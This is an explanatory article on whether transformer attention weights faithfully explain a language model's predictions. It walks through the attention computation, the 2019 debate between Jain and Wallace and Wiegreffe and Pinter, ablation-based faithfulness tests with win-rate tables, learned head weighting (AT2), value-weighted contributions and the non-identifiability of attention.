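# Explaining a language model's output: why attention weights need architecture and training data beside them

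## What attention weights are and what an explanation must answer

Attention is the operation that moves information from one place in a text to another inside a language model. A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. Almost all current models do this with the transformer, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. A transformer performs attention with components called attention heads. Each head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, in proportions that it computes from the text. These proportions are the attention weights. Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights for one position sum to 1. A table or heatmap of a head's weights for a text is called an attention map.

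Many people read such a map as the reason for the model's output. An attention-based explanation is any claim that uses a model's attention weights to explain why it gave an output. Whether the claim holds depends on what else the model did with the text and on what the person asking wanted to know.

A prompt might state that the capital of Poland is London and then ask what the capital of Poland is. The model may answer "London", which appears in the prompt, or "Warsaw", which it can only have learned in training. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) describes this test for countries and false capitals in general, and reports that models gave one of the two cities at least 80% of the time. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the test on 31 models in *Memory vs. Context?*.

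### One token through one layer

The model predicts the answer from the position of the last token in that prompt, the question mark. At every token position the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers, which starts out as a learned code for the token plus some information about its place in the text. The original transformer used 512 numbers per position; large models can use tens of thousands. Every layer adds its result to this vector and passes the sum on. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream, and researchers now usually analyze a transformer as a set of components adding to this shared sum.

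An attention head first multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices learned in training, producing a query, a key and a value. The head uses the queries and keys only to compute the attention weights. The value is the information the head takes from a token.

To find the weights for the question mark, the head compares the query at that position with the key at every position up to and including it. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. The head then divides by the square root of the vectors' length, because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would leave training with almost no signal to learn from. (Their queries and keys had 64 entries, so the divisor was 8.) Finally a function called the softmax turns the scores into shares. With $q_i$ for the query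 at the current position $i$, $k_j$ for the key at position $j$ and $d$ for the length of both, the attention weight is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Suppose there are only three tokens, and that after the division "London" scores 2, "Poland" 1 and "capital" 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give exactly the same weights. An attention weight therefore shows only how a token's score compares with the others in the same row. A weight of 0.67 could come from a strong match, or from a weak match when the others are even weaker.

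The sum in the formula stops at the current position because a model that generates text from left to right must not use later tokens. In practice, a mask sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, and the softmax turns those scores into weights of zero.

Now the head moves something. It multiplies each value vector by its attention weight, adds up the results, and passes the total through one more matrix, the output projection, which brings it back to the width of the residual stream. If $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the value matrix and the output projection, the head's contribution at position $i$ is

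$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the operation this way because it separates two functions. The query and key matrices determine which positions the head draws on, while the value matrix and output projection determine what it takes from them and how that affects the destination. An attention map displays only $a_{ij}$, so it doesn't show whether a large weight multiplies a vector that is close to zero.

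A second problem is that $x_j$ is more or less the token itself only in the first layer. In later layers, it also contains whatever earlier heads have copied to that position. For example, an early head could move information about "London" to the full stop that follows it. A later head that gives most of its weight to the full stop would then be retrieving information about "London", but its heatmap would highlight the full stop. Labelling a heatmap's columns with words is convenient, but the labels become less accurate with depth.

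All the heads of a layer work in parallel, and the layer adds their results to the residual stream. The feed-forward layer comes next. It processes one position at a time and has no attention weights. In the original design it expands the 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and compresses the rest back to 512, and the result also joins the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes a rough division of labour in which attention routes information between positions while feed-forward layers often transform it and retrieve facts. If that holds for the Polish example, much of the computation that produces "Warsaw" happens in feed-forward layers, which an attention map does not show.

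After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at the question mark by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a last softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Apart from a rescaling step between layers, everything up to the scores is addition, so the score for "Warsaw" is a sum of direct contributions from each head, each feed-forward layer and the starting vector. Ferrando and colleagues use this decomposition to measure each component separately. However, it counts only what a component adds directly to the score, and a head can also affect the score through later components.

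Current models vary the standard transformer design. Barez and colleagues mention grouped-query attention in Llama 3, where several heads share keys and values, and the mixture-of-experts design in DeepSeek-V3, which replaces one feed-forward layer with many smaller ones and sends each token through a few of them. The heads in these models still compute attention weights that sum to 1, and these weights leave out the same information as in the standard design.

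### There is no single attention map

A language model produces many attention maps for a single output, so the phrase "the attention map" is misleading. The smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model used in much of the early research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 maps for every text. For a prompt of 20 tokens, each map holds 210 weights (one for the first token, two for the second and so on), and the 144 maps together hold 30,240. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it produces even more maps.

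Attention maps differ a good deal from head to head. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019) points out that heads share no parameters, so each can have its own pattern. One GPT-2 head shown in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) gives most of its weight to the previous token. Vaswani and colleagues printed maps from the fifth of their model's six encoder layers, in which many heads linked the verb "making" to the distant words "more difficult", while two heads seemed to connect "its" with its referent. Anyone who presents one heatmap as the explanation of an output has chosen it from many, and readers should want to know how. Averaging over heads avoids that choice, but no component of the model computes the averaged map, because each head applies its own weights to its own value vectors.

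When the model reaches the question mark, it computes its attention weights once, in the same computation that produces the probabilities of both "London" and "Warsaw". Software then usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, so two runs of the same prompt can give different answers with identical attention maps. The maps therefore cannot by themselves explain why the model gave one city and not the other.

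### How heatmaps became explanations

People began reading attention weights as reasons before the transformer existed, in machine translation, where that reading was easiest to justify. Neural translation systems of the early 2010s commonly compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector, and their quality fell as sentences grew longer. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) described a system that instead computed a new weighted sum of the source positions for each word it produced. The paper showed the weights as a grid, with English along one side, French along the other, and brighter squares for larger weights. The bright squares mostly followed the diagonal, but left it where French orders words differently. For "European Economic Area", the weight for the French "zone" was on "Area", two words further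 on, and the weights for the following French words moved back one English word at a time. Bahdanau and colleagues concluded that the grid showed which source positions "were considered more important" for each word.

That claim was reasonable for that system, which had one set of weights per output word, where a transformer has hundreds. A bilingual reader can also spot some errors in a translation heatmap, because they know that "zone" corresponds to "Area". *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) shows its heatmaps beside reference alignments. The same comparison contained an early warning, because different attention designs produced visibly different heatmaps, some much sharper than others. The vectors that Bahdanau and colleagues weighted also came from a network that had processed the sentence in both directions, so the vector for "Area" already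 contained some information about the whole sentence.

People soon began reading attention this way in tasks that offer no such check. *AttViz* (2020) lists uses of attention pictures in natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and in debugging models. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) quotes a 2016 sentence as the field's common view: "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". But no reference alignment exists for why a system judged a film review to be negative. If a heatmap highlights the review's harsh words, a reader can establish only that it looks right.

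The same expectation carried over to transformers. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned as a side benefit that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models". *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019) presented BertViz, a publicly available tool for viewing the attention heads of GPT-2 and of BERT, a widely used Google model. That same year, Jain and Wallace wrote that, as far as they knew, no one had formally tested the assumption that heavily weighted words are responsible for the output, and their own tests started a dispute.

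### Three questions in one

Someone who asks why a model produced an output may want to know any of three things. The first is which parts of the input mattered. For the Polish prompt, a direct way to find out is to delete the sentence about London and measure how far the probability of "London" falls. The second is which components computed the answer. Perhaps a head copied "London" from the first sentence, or a feed-forward layer raised the score of "Warsaw" when the vector for "Poland" reached it. The third is why training produced those components, and the answer lies in the training data, for instance in the documents that name Warsaw as the capital of Poland.

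*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats these as a single mathematical problem, in which a method scores input features, model components or training examples for a given output. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes nearly the same division, with the model's parameters in place of components. The shared form is convenient for theory, but in practice it probably makes confusion easier, because a list of scored items can look like the answer to a different question from the one it answers.

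An attention map gives direct evidence on part of the question about inputs, since it shows which positions one head drew on and in what proportions. It doesn't show the size or content of what the head copied, or trace information that reached the answer in several hops through other positions. It also helps with part of the question about components, because knowing where a particular head copied from narrows down what that head could have been doing. It contains no information about the feed-forward layers. Barez and colleagues make the related point that, more generally, methods that score input tokens indicate which inputs matter for a prediction, but not necessarily how the model processes them.

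An attention map does not show how training produced the matrices behind it. The head computes new weights for each text, but it uses matrices that were fixed before the prompt arrived. Suppose the model answers "Warsaw" to a prompt that does not contain the word. A map of the prompt has no column for "Warsaw". The token with the highest weight may well be "Poland", and the explainer still has to account for the step from the country to its capital.

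Which question matters depends on who is asking. A person checking a summary against a source document mainly wants to know which inputs influenced it, while an engineer repairing a fault needs to know which components caused it. In an example from *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a model outputs what looks like someone's home address. An auditor wants to find that address in the training set, and even an accurate heatmap over the prompt would not help.

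### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can address the right question and sound right to people but still be wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the prediction, which here means that it matches what determined the output. It is plausible if people find it convincing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility in this sense does not depend on whether the model was correct or the explanation was faithful.

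The explanations to worry about are those that are plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's actual reasons. An implausible explanation might make the judge more cautious.

Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary system that shows why an explanation's usefulness to people is a poor test of its faithfulness. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to distrust outputs whose heatmaps highlight punctuation, and they make better decisions. Yet every heatmap is false, because the highlighted tokens had nothing to do with the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg would also keep human judges out of the evaluation of faithfulness, because a person who could tell by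 looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

On this view, a heatmap is a claim that some parts of the input mattered more to the output than others, and experiments can check it. The claim rests on the assumption that different parts of the input contribute independently, which Jacovi and Goldberg spell out but don't endorse. This assumption fits the Polish prompt poorly. "London" matters there because it follows "the capital of Poland is", and the same word would presumably matter very little in a sentence about the weather. A heatmap that gives each word a separate brightness can't show this dependence on context.

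An attention map can still be a faithful explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to simplify and therefore to fail on some input, so they propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or even for a single input. A method might be more faithful on film reviews than on question answering. Testing attention weights this way means changing a particular model's attention weights or input and measuring the effect on its prediction.

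## Testing whether attention weights account for a prediction

Suppose a heatmap of the Polish prompt is brightest on "London". To test whether "London" mattered more to the answer than the darker tokens did, one can compare the weights with other measures of importance, change the weights and leave the rest of the model alone, or change the text. Most of these tests come from a 2019 dispute about small text classifiers. Results on current language models are newer and more mixed.

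### Comparing the weights with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared that ranking with two others. For the gradient ranking, they held the attention weights fixed and computed how much the prediction would change if each word's input changed very slightly. For the leave-one-out ranking, they reran the model with one word deleted, once for each word, and recorded how much the prediction changed.

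They measured agreement with Kendall's tau. If $C$ is the number of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders, then, leaving ties aside,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

so 1 means full agreement and 0 means no relation.

Each model had an encoder, which turned the words into vectors, and one attention layer, which weighted those vectors and added them up for the final prediction. None of the models was a transformer. The main encoder was a BiLSTM, a network that reads the text word by word in both directions, so each word's vector can contain information about all the other words. With this encoder, tau between attention and gradients averaged 0.37 on IMDB, a collection of film reviews. This means the two rankings agreed on the order of a little over two thirds of word pairs, while unrelated rankings would agree on half. On 20 Newsgroups,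 where the task was to tell hockey posts from baseball posts, tau was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. Leave-one-out gave similar or lower values.

Jain and Wallace then kept the attention mechanism but replaced the BiLSTM with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately. Tau between attention weights and gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets, and from 0.17 to 0.84 on one artificial question-answering task. How well the weights tracked importance therefore depended on how the encoder had processed the words. With the simple encoder, a weight on "waste" applies to that word alone, whereas the BiLSTM also brings information from other words into that position. Transformers mix information too, so the BiLSTM results are probably the better guide to them, at least beyond the first layer.

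Tau may understate how well two rankings agree on a long review, because it counts every word, including the many that hardly matter and whose order is close to arbitrary. Jain and Wallace accepted that this noise might lower their figures, but pointed out that it should also affect the comparison between gradients and leave-one-out, which still agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with attention on all but one dataset. They left open whether attention might correctly pick out the few most important words. They also didn't treat gradients or leave-one-out as the truth, so a low tau shows only that at least one of the two rankings is misleading.

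Whether attention weights account for a prediction also seems to depend on the task. The 2021 review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* describes a study in which attention agreed with importance measures when the model related two texts, but not when it classified a single text.

### Changing the weights and keeping the words

If attention weights explain a prediction, quite different weights should lead to a different prediction. Jain and Wallace first tested this by shuffling the weights. They kept the encoder's vectors fixed, randomly reassigned the weights to positions 100 times per text, and took the median change in the output. In many texts, shuffling hardly changed the output even though a single word had a large weight and a heatmap would have made the explanation look simple.

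They also used an optimizer to search, for each text, for weights as different as possible from the original ones that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). It often found weights almost as different as the distance measure allows. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the alternative weights emphasized "was", but the model still gave the review a score of 0.01, which is clearly negative. Such alternatives exist because many weightings of the same vectors give nearly the same sum.

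In at least one case, the attention weights did seem to account for the prediction. In hospital discharge summaries of patients whom the model classified as diabetic, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search found only alternatives fairly similar to the original weights. Jain and Wallace suspected that a few words in these summaries are near-certain signs of diabetes, so the prediction changes sharply when the attention layer gives them too little weight.

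### Do the alternative weights count?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the inference from alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights from the text, using parameters learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had cut that link and searched for new weights for each text separately, so they had not shown that any single model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only possible one. A classifier that reduces 179 word vectors to one number can reach that number in many ways, and the existence of other ways doesn't make the actual one false.

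This reply works better against the searched-for weights than against the shuffled ones, because the shuffling result doesn't depend on the shuffled weights being realistic. The model did use "waste" and not "was", but an explanation is supposed to identify what determined the output. If almost any distribution of weights would have produced the same output, this particular distribution determined very little.

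Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed tests of their own, the simplest of which should come first if the model can be retrained. They trained the same BiLSTM classifiers with all attention weights fixed to be equal and compared F1, an accuracy score between 0 and 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. On AG News, where the task was to separate business from world news, F1 went from 0.964 to 0.960. On the diabetes task, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. If a model does just as well with equal weights, its attention layer adds little, and there is not much point in interpreting it. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped AG News and 20 Newsgroups for this reason. This also somewhat weakens the earlier results, because 20 Newsgroups had produced some of the lowest correlations.

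They next retrained the model eight times from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights varied without a deliberate search for different ones. The weights varied surprisingly little for short film-review sentences but a lot for discharge summaries of patients without diabetes, which makes it less impressive that a search could find very different weights for those summaries.

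They also built the kind of alternative they thought Jain and Wallace should have used, a complete second model trained to match the first model's predictions while attending differently. On IMDB, the second model scored 0.906, about the same as the first model's 0.902, with clearly different attention. The differences in attention were smaller than in the text-by-text search, though, and how far attention could move without hurting the predictions depended on the dataset. A model can therefore use a feature that its attention map does not highlight.

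Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the weights are useful outside the model that produced them. They took a simple network that sees each word without its neighbours and had it combine the words using different sets of attention weights. On the diabetes task, the network reached an F1 of 0.753 with weights from the original BiLSTM model, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, 0.503 with weights from the second, adversarial model, and 0.404 with equal weights. The original weights also beat the adversarial ones on IMDB, 0.905 to 0.700, but the two did equally well on a task about types of anemia (0.931 and 0.932). Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the anemia result to the dataset's mostly positive cases and handful of telling words, which kept the adversarial weights closer to the original ones.

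These results show that learned attention weights are not arbitrary. They are weaker evidence that the weights are faithful. They show that the heavily weighted words are informative about the diagnosis, but a model can put weight on informative words and still base its prediction on something else.

### Erasing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a less demanding claim. They set the encoder aside and tested only whether attention weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance. To remove a vector, they set its weight to zero and scaled up the remaining weights so that they again summed to 1. Without the rescaling, the weights would have summed to less than 1, which never happened in training. The word at the removed vector's position stayed in the text, so vectors at other positions could still contain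 information about it.

They tried this on topic and review-rating classifiers, some of which weighted words and others whole sentences. Removing the vector with the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, as expected, but the effect was often tiny even when the difference in weight was large. In the sentence-weighting models with a recurrent encoder, removing the top sentence left the predicted class unchanged for at least 84% of test documents on every dataset, although these models typically weighted ten sentences or fewer. Repetition presumably explains part of this. A question about sports may mention sports in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it.

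To deal with repetition, Serrano and Smith removed vectors one at a time, starting with the highest attention weight, until the predicted class changed. A better ranking should need fewer removals. Ranking by attention often needed fewer than a random order, but ranking by gradient frequently needed fewer still. For every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking did better on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did. In many cases the class changed only after they had removed a large share of the vectors, including many with very small weights, so the few words with the highest weights were not the reason for the decision.

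The encoder mattered here too. The predicted class changed sooner when the encoder combined each word only with its near neighbours, and much sooner when there was no encoder. In the models without one, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Together with Jain and Wallace's results for a simple encoder, this is good evidence that much of the problem comes from the encoder mixing information between words before attention is applied. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) also found that low-weighted vectors mattered to the decisions of an ordinary LSTM, but presented modified models in which a few top-weighted vectors accounted for the decision.

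Serrano and Smith warned that their stopping rule wouldn't work well for language modelling. A classifier with five or ten classes changes its decision only when something important is missing, while a model choosing from its whole vocabulary might switch words after almost any disturbance. A better measure for language models is how far the probability of the original output falls.

### Removing words, and why that can mislead

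Input ablation changes the text itself. Researchers usually run it in one of two directions. A test of comprehensiveness removes the words that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the prediction suffers. A test of sufficiency keeps only those words and checks whether the prediction survives. Both come close to what people mean when they say that a word mattered, which is why researchers often use ablation as the standard for judging other methods. (Activation patching follows a similar logic inside the model, by replacing internal values.)

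Ablation results can also be hard to interpret. Deleting "London" from the Polish prompt leaves "The capital of Poland is." as the first sentence, so any change in the answer could come from the missing city, the broken sentence or both. Replacing "London" with "Paris" keeps the sentence intact but tests something slightly different, because the model now has another false capital to copy. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only relative to a stated set of interventions and within a stated margin of error, and it requires that the model was trained on those interventions. Few language models have had such training, so for most of them the choice of intervention remains a judgement call.

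Repetition can also hide an effect. If a document states a fact twice, deleting either statement alone may not change the prediction, so leave-one-out would score both as unimportant.

The size of the deleted piece affects how closely models agree on which parts of a text matter. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) measures this agreement to examine whether open models can stand in for closed ones, whose internals are not available. On yes-or-no reading questions, the median agreement score was 0.451 when the researchers deleted whole sentences and 0.168 when they deleted single words. Agreement was high on how strongly a deletion disturbed the models' internal state, but low on which answer it pushed them towards.

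Some tests turn importance scores into probabilities of keeping each word, so they can also reward a method just for giving higher scores and keeping more of the text. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found that under one such rule, random scores kept about 80 words of a film review on average, compared with 17 for attention, and scored much better than attention on sufficiency. Their correction rescales every method's scores so that all of them keep the same expected share of words.

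Removing a word makes all the attention heads compute new weights for the altered text, so the measured effect includes the change in weights as well as the loss of the word's content. Holding the original weights fixed isolates the loss of content but puts the model in a state that no real text would produce. Someone who wants to know what would have happened without the word should let the weights change.

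### What the tests find on language models

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, ran a sufficiency test on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and added the comparison with chance that most earlier evaluations lacked. They averaged the attention weights over all heads and layers and kept the 20% of tokens that scored highest. They then either deleted the other tokens or replaced them with tokens from other texts in the dataset, filtering out tokens that would give away a label. With $s$ for the model's score for its original prediction, the share of that prediction that survives is

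$$\frac{s(\text{kept tokens}) - s(\text{empty text})}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{empty text})}$$

In one example, a model rates the phrase "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" positive with a score of 0.78, compared with 0.50 for an empty text. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, which preserves 79% of the difference between those scores. If random words replace the removed ones, the score is 0.61 and only 39% of the difference remains.

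A percentage like this means little without a comparison, because two random words might do equally well. Basu and Chakraborty therefore drew 50 random token sets of the same size for each text, using up to 500 texts per dataset. The win rate is how often the explanation's tokens preserved more than the random ones. Chance would give 50%, and they call an explanation faithful if its win rate is above 60%. The table shows their win rates for attention, first with deletion and then with replacement.

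| Model | Film-review sentences (SST-2) | Full film reviews (IMDB) | Inference (e-SNLI) | News topics (AG News) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
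| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

In 11 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, attention wins more than 60% of comparisons under both deletion and replacement. In four it wins less than 50% under both, though three of those four are close enough to 50% to be due to chance. Six of the 11 successes are on the inference task and none is on single film-review sentences, even though people often demonstrate heatmaps on that kind of text. The two methods disagree most for Llama 3.2 on inference, where attention wins 86.4% of comparisons under deletion and 42.6% under replacement, so someone who had run only one of these tests would have reported a confident and possibly wrong result.

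GPT-2's win rate for attention also varied with the wording of the prompt, from 43.4% to 72.7% across five prompts for the same film-review task. A high win rate doesn't mean the model does the task well. GPT-2 got only 31 to 34% of the inference examples right, about what guessing among three labels would give, yet its win rate for attention reached 95.5% with one prompt.

Gradients were no safer. With deletion, Basu and Chakraborty found 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and explanation method with win rates below 50%, and 14 of those 18 were gradients. On film-review sentences, attention beat gradients for all seven models. In some of the worst cases the gradient method picked out the word "a" and ignored "gorgeous". It did better elsewhere, and Llama 3.1 on inference reached 97.2% with gradients against 85.2% with attention. These figures weaken one of the older arguments. If gradients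 can do worse than random tokens, then disagreement with gradients, which counted against attention in 2019, isn't much of a charge against attention in these models. (The leave-one-out results from 2019 don't have this problem.)

Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether explanations that people would agree with are more faithful. The inference dataset includes the words that human annotators marked as reasons. For three models, they measured how much the top tokens overlapped with those words and correlated the overlap with the win rate. The correlations were all between −0.02 and 0.04. With 351 to 493 texts per test, they could have missed a weak relationship, but not a strong one. So at least on this dataset, heatmaps that highlighted sensible words were not noticeably more likely to be faithful.

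Huang and Chan ran a second test on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using only last-layer attention and applying their correction for the number of words kept. On sufficiency, attention beat random scores for both models, by 0.493 to 0.427 for one and 0.461 to 0.365 for the other. On comprehensiveness, attention and random scores were roughly level, at 0.768 against 0.779 and 0.507 against 0.499. The ICE win rates also come from a sufficiency test. The favourable evidence for raw attention therefore mostly shows that the highlighted words are enough to sustain a prediction, and is much weaker evidence of whether the prediction needed them.

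None of these models is among the leading ones of 2026. Both studies also used crude summaries of attention, and a single well-chosen head might account for a prediction better than an average over hundreds of heads.

### Learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found a way to choose which attention heads to use. They asked Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, about the shortest field goal in a report of an American football match. One head gave high weights to the distances of the three field goals that the answer mentioned, while two others gave high weights to apparently unrelated words. Averaging over all heads counts these three equally, and in this example the token with the highest average weight looked arbitrary.

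Their method, AT2, gives each head a coefficient. If $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to a piece of text $s$, averaged over the tokens of the answer, the importance of $s$ is

$$w(s) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s)$$

The researchers fitted the coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ using ablations. For each of 2,000 training examples, they blocked a random half of the text 32 times and recorded the probability of the original answer each time. They then chose coefficients so that the summed importance of the remaining pieces tracked those probabilities. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model. Explaining a new answer then takes less computation than another run, because the model has already computed the attention weights.

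Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on new examples by checking how far the answer's probability fell when they removed the five top-ranked pieces, and whether the scores predicted the effects of random ablations. AT2 consistently beat both gradients and averaged attention. It did about as well as running dozens of ablations on every new example, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did poorly. Coefficients learned on general instructions worked nearly as well as coefficients learned on the task at hand. The method also worked for tracing a reasoning model's final answer to its own intermediate text. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to images, using each head's attention to predict what would happen if the model could not attend to a given region.

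AT2 is the best case so far for attention as an explanation, but its reliability comes from the ablations used to learn which heads to trust, which the weights alone didn't show. Its scores therefore have the same weaknesses as the ablations. AT2 blocks text by stopping every head from attending to it, so it seems natural that attention weights should predict the effect. They might be worse at predicting the effect of rewriting the text. The coefficients also have to be learned again for each new model.

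### What each result allows someone to claim

The tests support different claims, so a pass on one can't replace a pass on another. In the table, a pass means a result that favours attention as an explanation.

| Test | What a pass supports | What a failure supports |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining with equal weights | The task needs learned attention weights, so they are worth interpreting | The weights do too little on this task to explain much |
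| Comparison with gradients or leave-one-out | The weights rank words much as another imperfect measure does | At least one of the two rankings is misleading |
| Shuffled or searched-for weights | The prediction depended on how the model distributed its attention | The prediction did not require this distribution, although the model did use it |
| Guiding a simple model | The highlighted words are informative about the task | The weights don't work as a guide to single words, though they may still suit the original model |
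| Erasing weights in order | The attention layer relied most on the positions with the largest weights | Larger weights do not mean greater importance in that layer |
| Removing or replacing words, compared with random words | The highlighted words mattered more than chance, for that model, task, prompt and type of removal | The heatmap has no support as an account of which words mattered |

Someone with a finished language model can rarely retrain it, so they will mostly rely on the test in the last row. It is worth running that test with both deletion and replacement, because Llama 3.2 would have passed one and failed the other.

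Win rates and correlations measure how a method performs over hundreds of texts. Even with Qwen's 94.9% on film reviews, the heatmap may be wrong for some reviews, and the figure doesn't identify which ones. To explain a single output, one has to run the ablation on the text that produced it. The attention map is useful beforehand as a quick way to choose which words to ablate.

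## Measuring what each attended token contributes

Ablation can show that a word with a large attention weight hardly mattered, but it can't show why. Part of the reason is that the word's value vector may be close to zero, or may push the model away from the answer. Several measures try to account for value vectors, and others follow attention through more than one layer.

### From weights to contributions

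Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term first. With $v_j$ for the value vector of token $j$ and $W_O$ for the output projection, the head's output at position $i$ is therefore

$$o_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, \tilde v_j, \qquad \tilde v_j = v_j W_O$$

The projected value vector $\tilde v_j$ is what the head would add to the residual stream if all its attention weight were on token $j$. The token's actual contribution is this vector multiplied by the token's attention weight.

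To measure the effect on a particular answer, we also need the matrix that produces the final scores, which has one vector for each token in the vocabulary. If $u$ is the vector for "London" and we ignore the rescaling, token $j$ adds $a_{ij}\,(\tilde v_j \cdot u)$ directly to the score of "London".

Suppose that one head at the question mark of the Polish prompt attends to only three tokens:

| Token | Attention weight | Push towards "London" at full weight | Contribution |
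|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| "London" | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| "Poland" | 0.1 | −3.0 | −0.30 |

A heatmap of this head's attention weights would be brightest on the full stop, which contributes least to the score of "London". "Poland" has the smallest weight but the largest contribution, which lowers the score. The three contributions sum to −0.03, so the head slightly lowers the score overall, even though 90% of its weight is on tokens that raise it.

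The model scores "Warsaw" with a different vector, so the same three weights produce different contributions to its score. Contributions can help explain why one city scored higher than the other, which an attention map cannot do.

A token's contribution differs from the effect of removing it. If the head could no longer attend to "Poland", the softmax would raise the other two weights to about 0.78 and 0.22. The total would rise by 0.33 to 0.30, although the contribution of "Poland" was −0.30. The gap is small here but can be large when the removed token had a high weight.

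### Different weights, same output

Suppose three tokens have the one-dimensional value vectors 1, 2 and 3. Attention weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give a weighted sum of 2, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The rest of the model receives the same number in both cases, even though the first heatmap is brightest in the middle and the second is brightest at the two ends.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that this happens in any transformer once the text is long enough. If each value vector has $d$ numbers, a set of weights has to satisfy $d$ equations to produce a given output, and one more equation to sum to 1. A text of $n$ tokens has $n$ weights. When $n$ is greater than $d + 1$, there are more weights than equations, which leaves at least

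$$n - d - 1$$

independent directions in which the weights can move without changing the output. In the example with three tokens there is one such direction: raise both outer weights by some amount and lower the middle one by twice that amount. Weights can't fall below zero, but the softmax gives every token at least a little weight, so a small enough move is always possible. There may be very little room to move when a head puts nearly all its weight on one token.

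The value vectors in the base version of BERT have 64 numbers, so with a text of 512 tokens, the attention weights can change in at least 447 directions without changing the head's output. The Polish prompt has only about 20 tokens, so the proof doesn't apply to it for a head of that size. The proof is relevant to long documents, and in a model that generates text from left to right, it applies only at positions far enough into the text.

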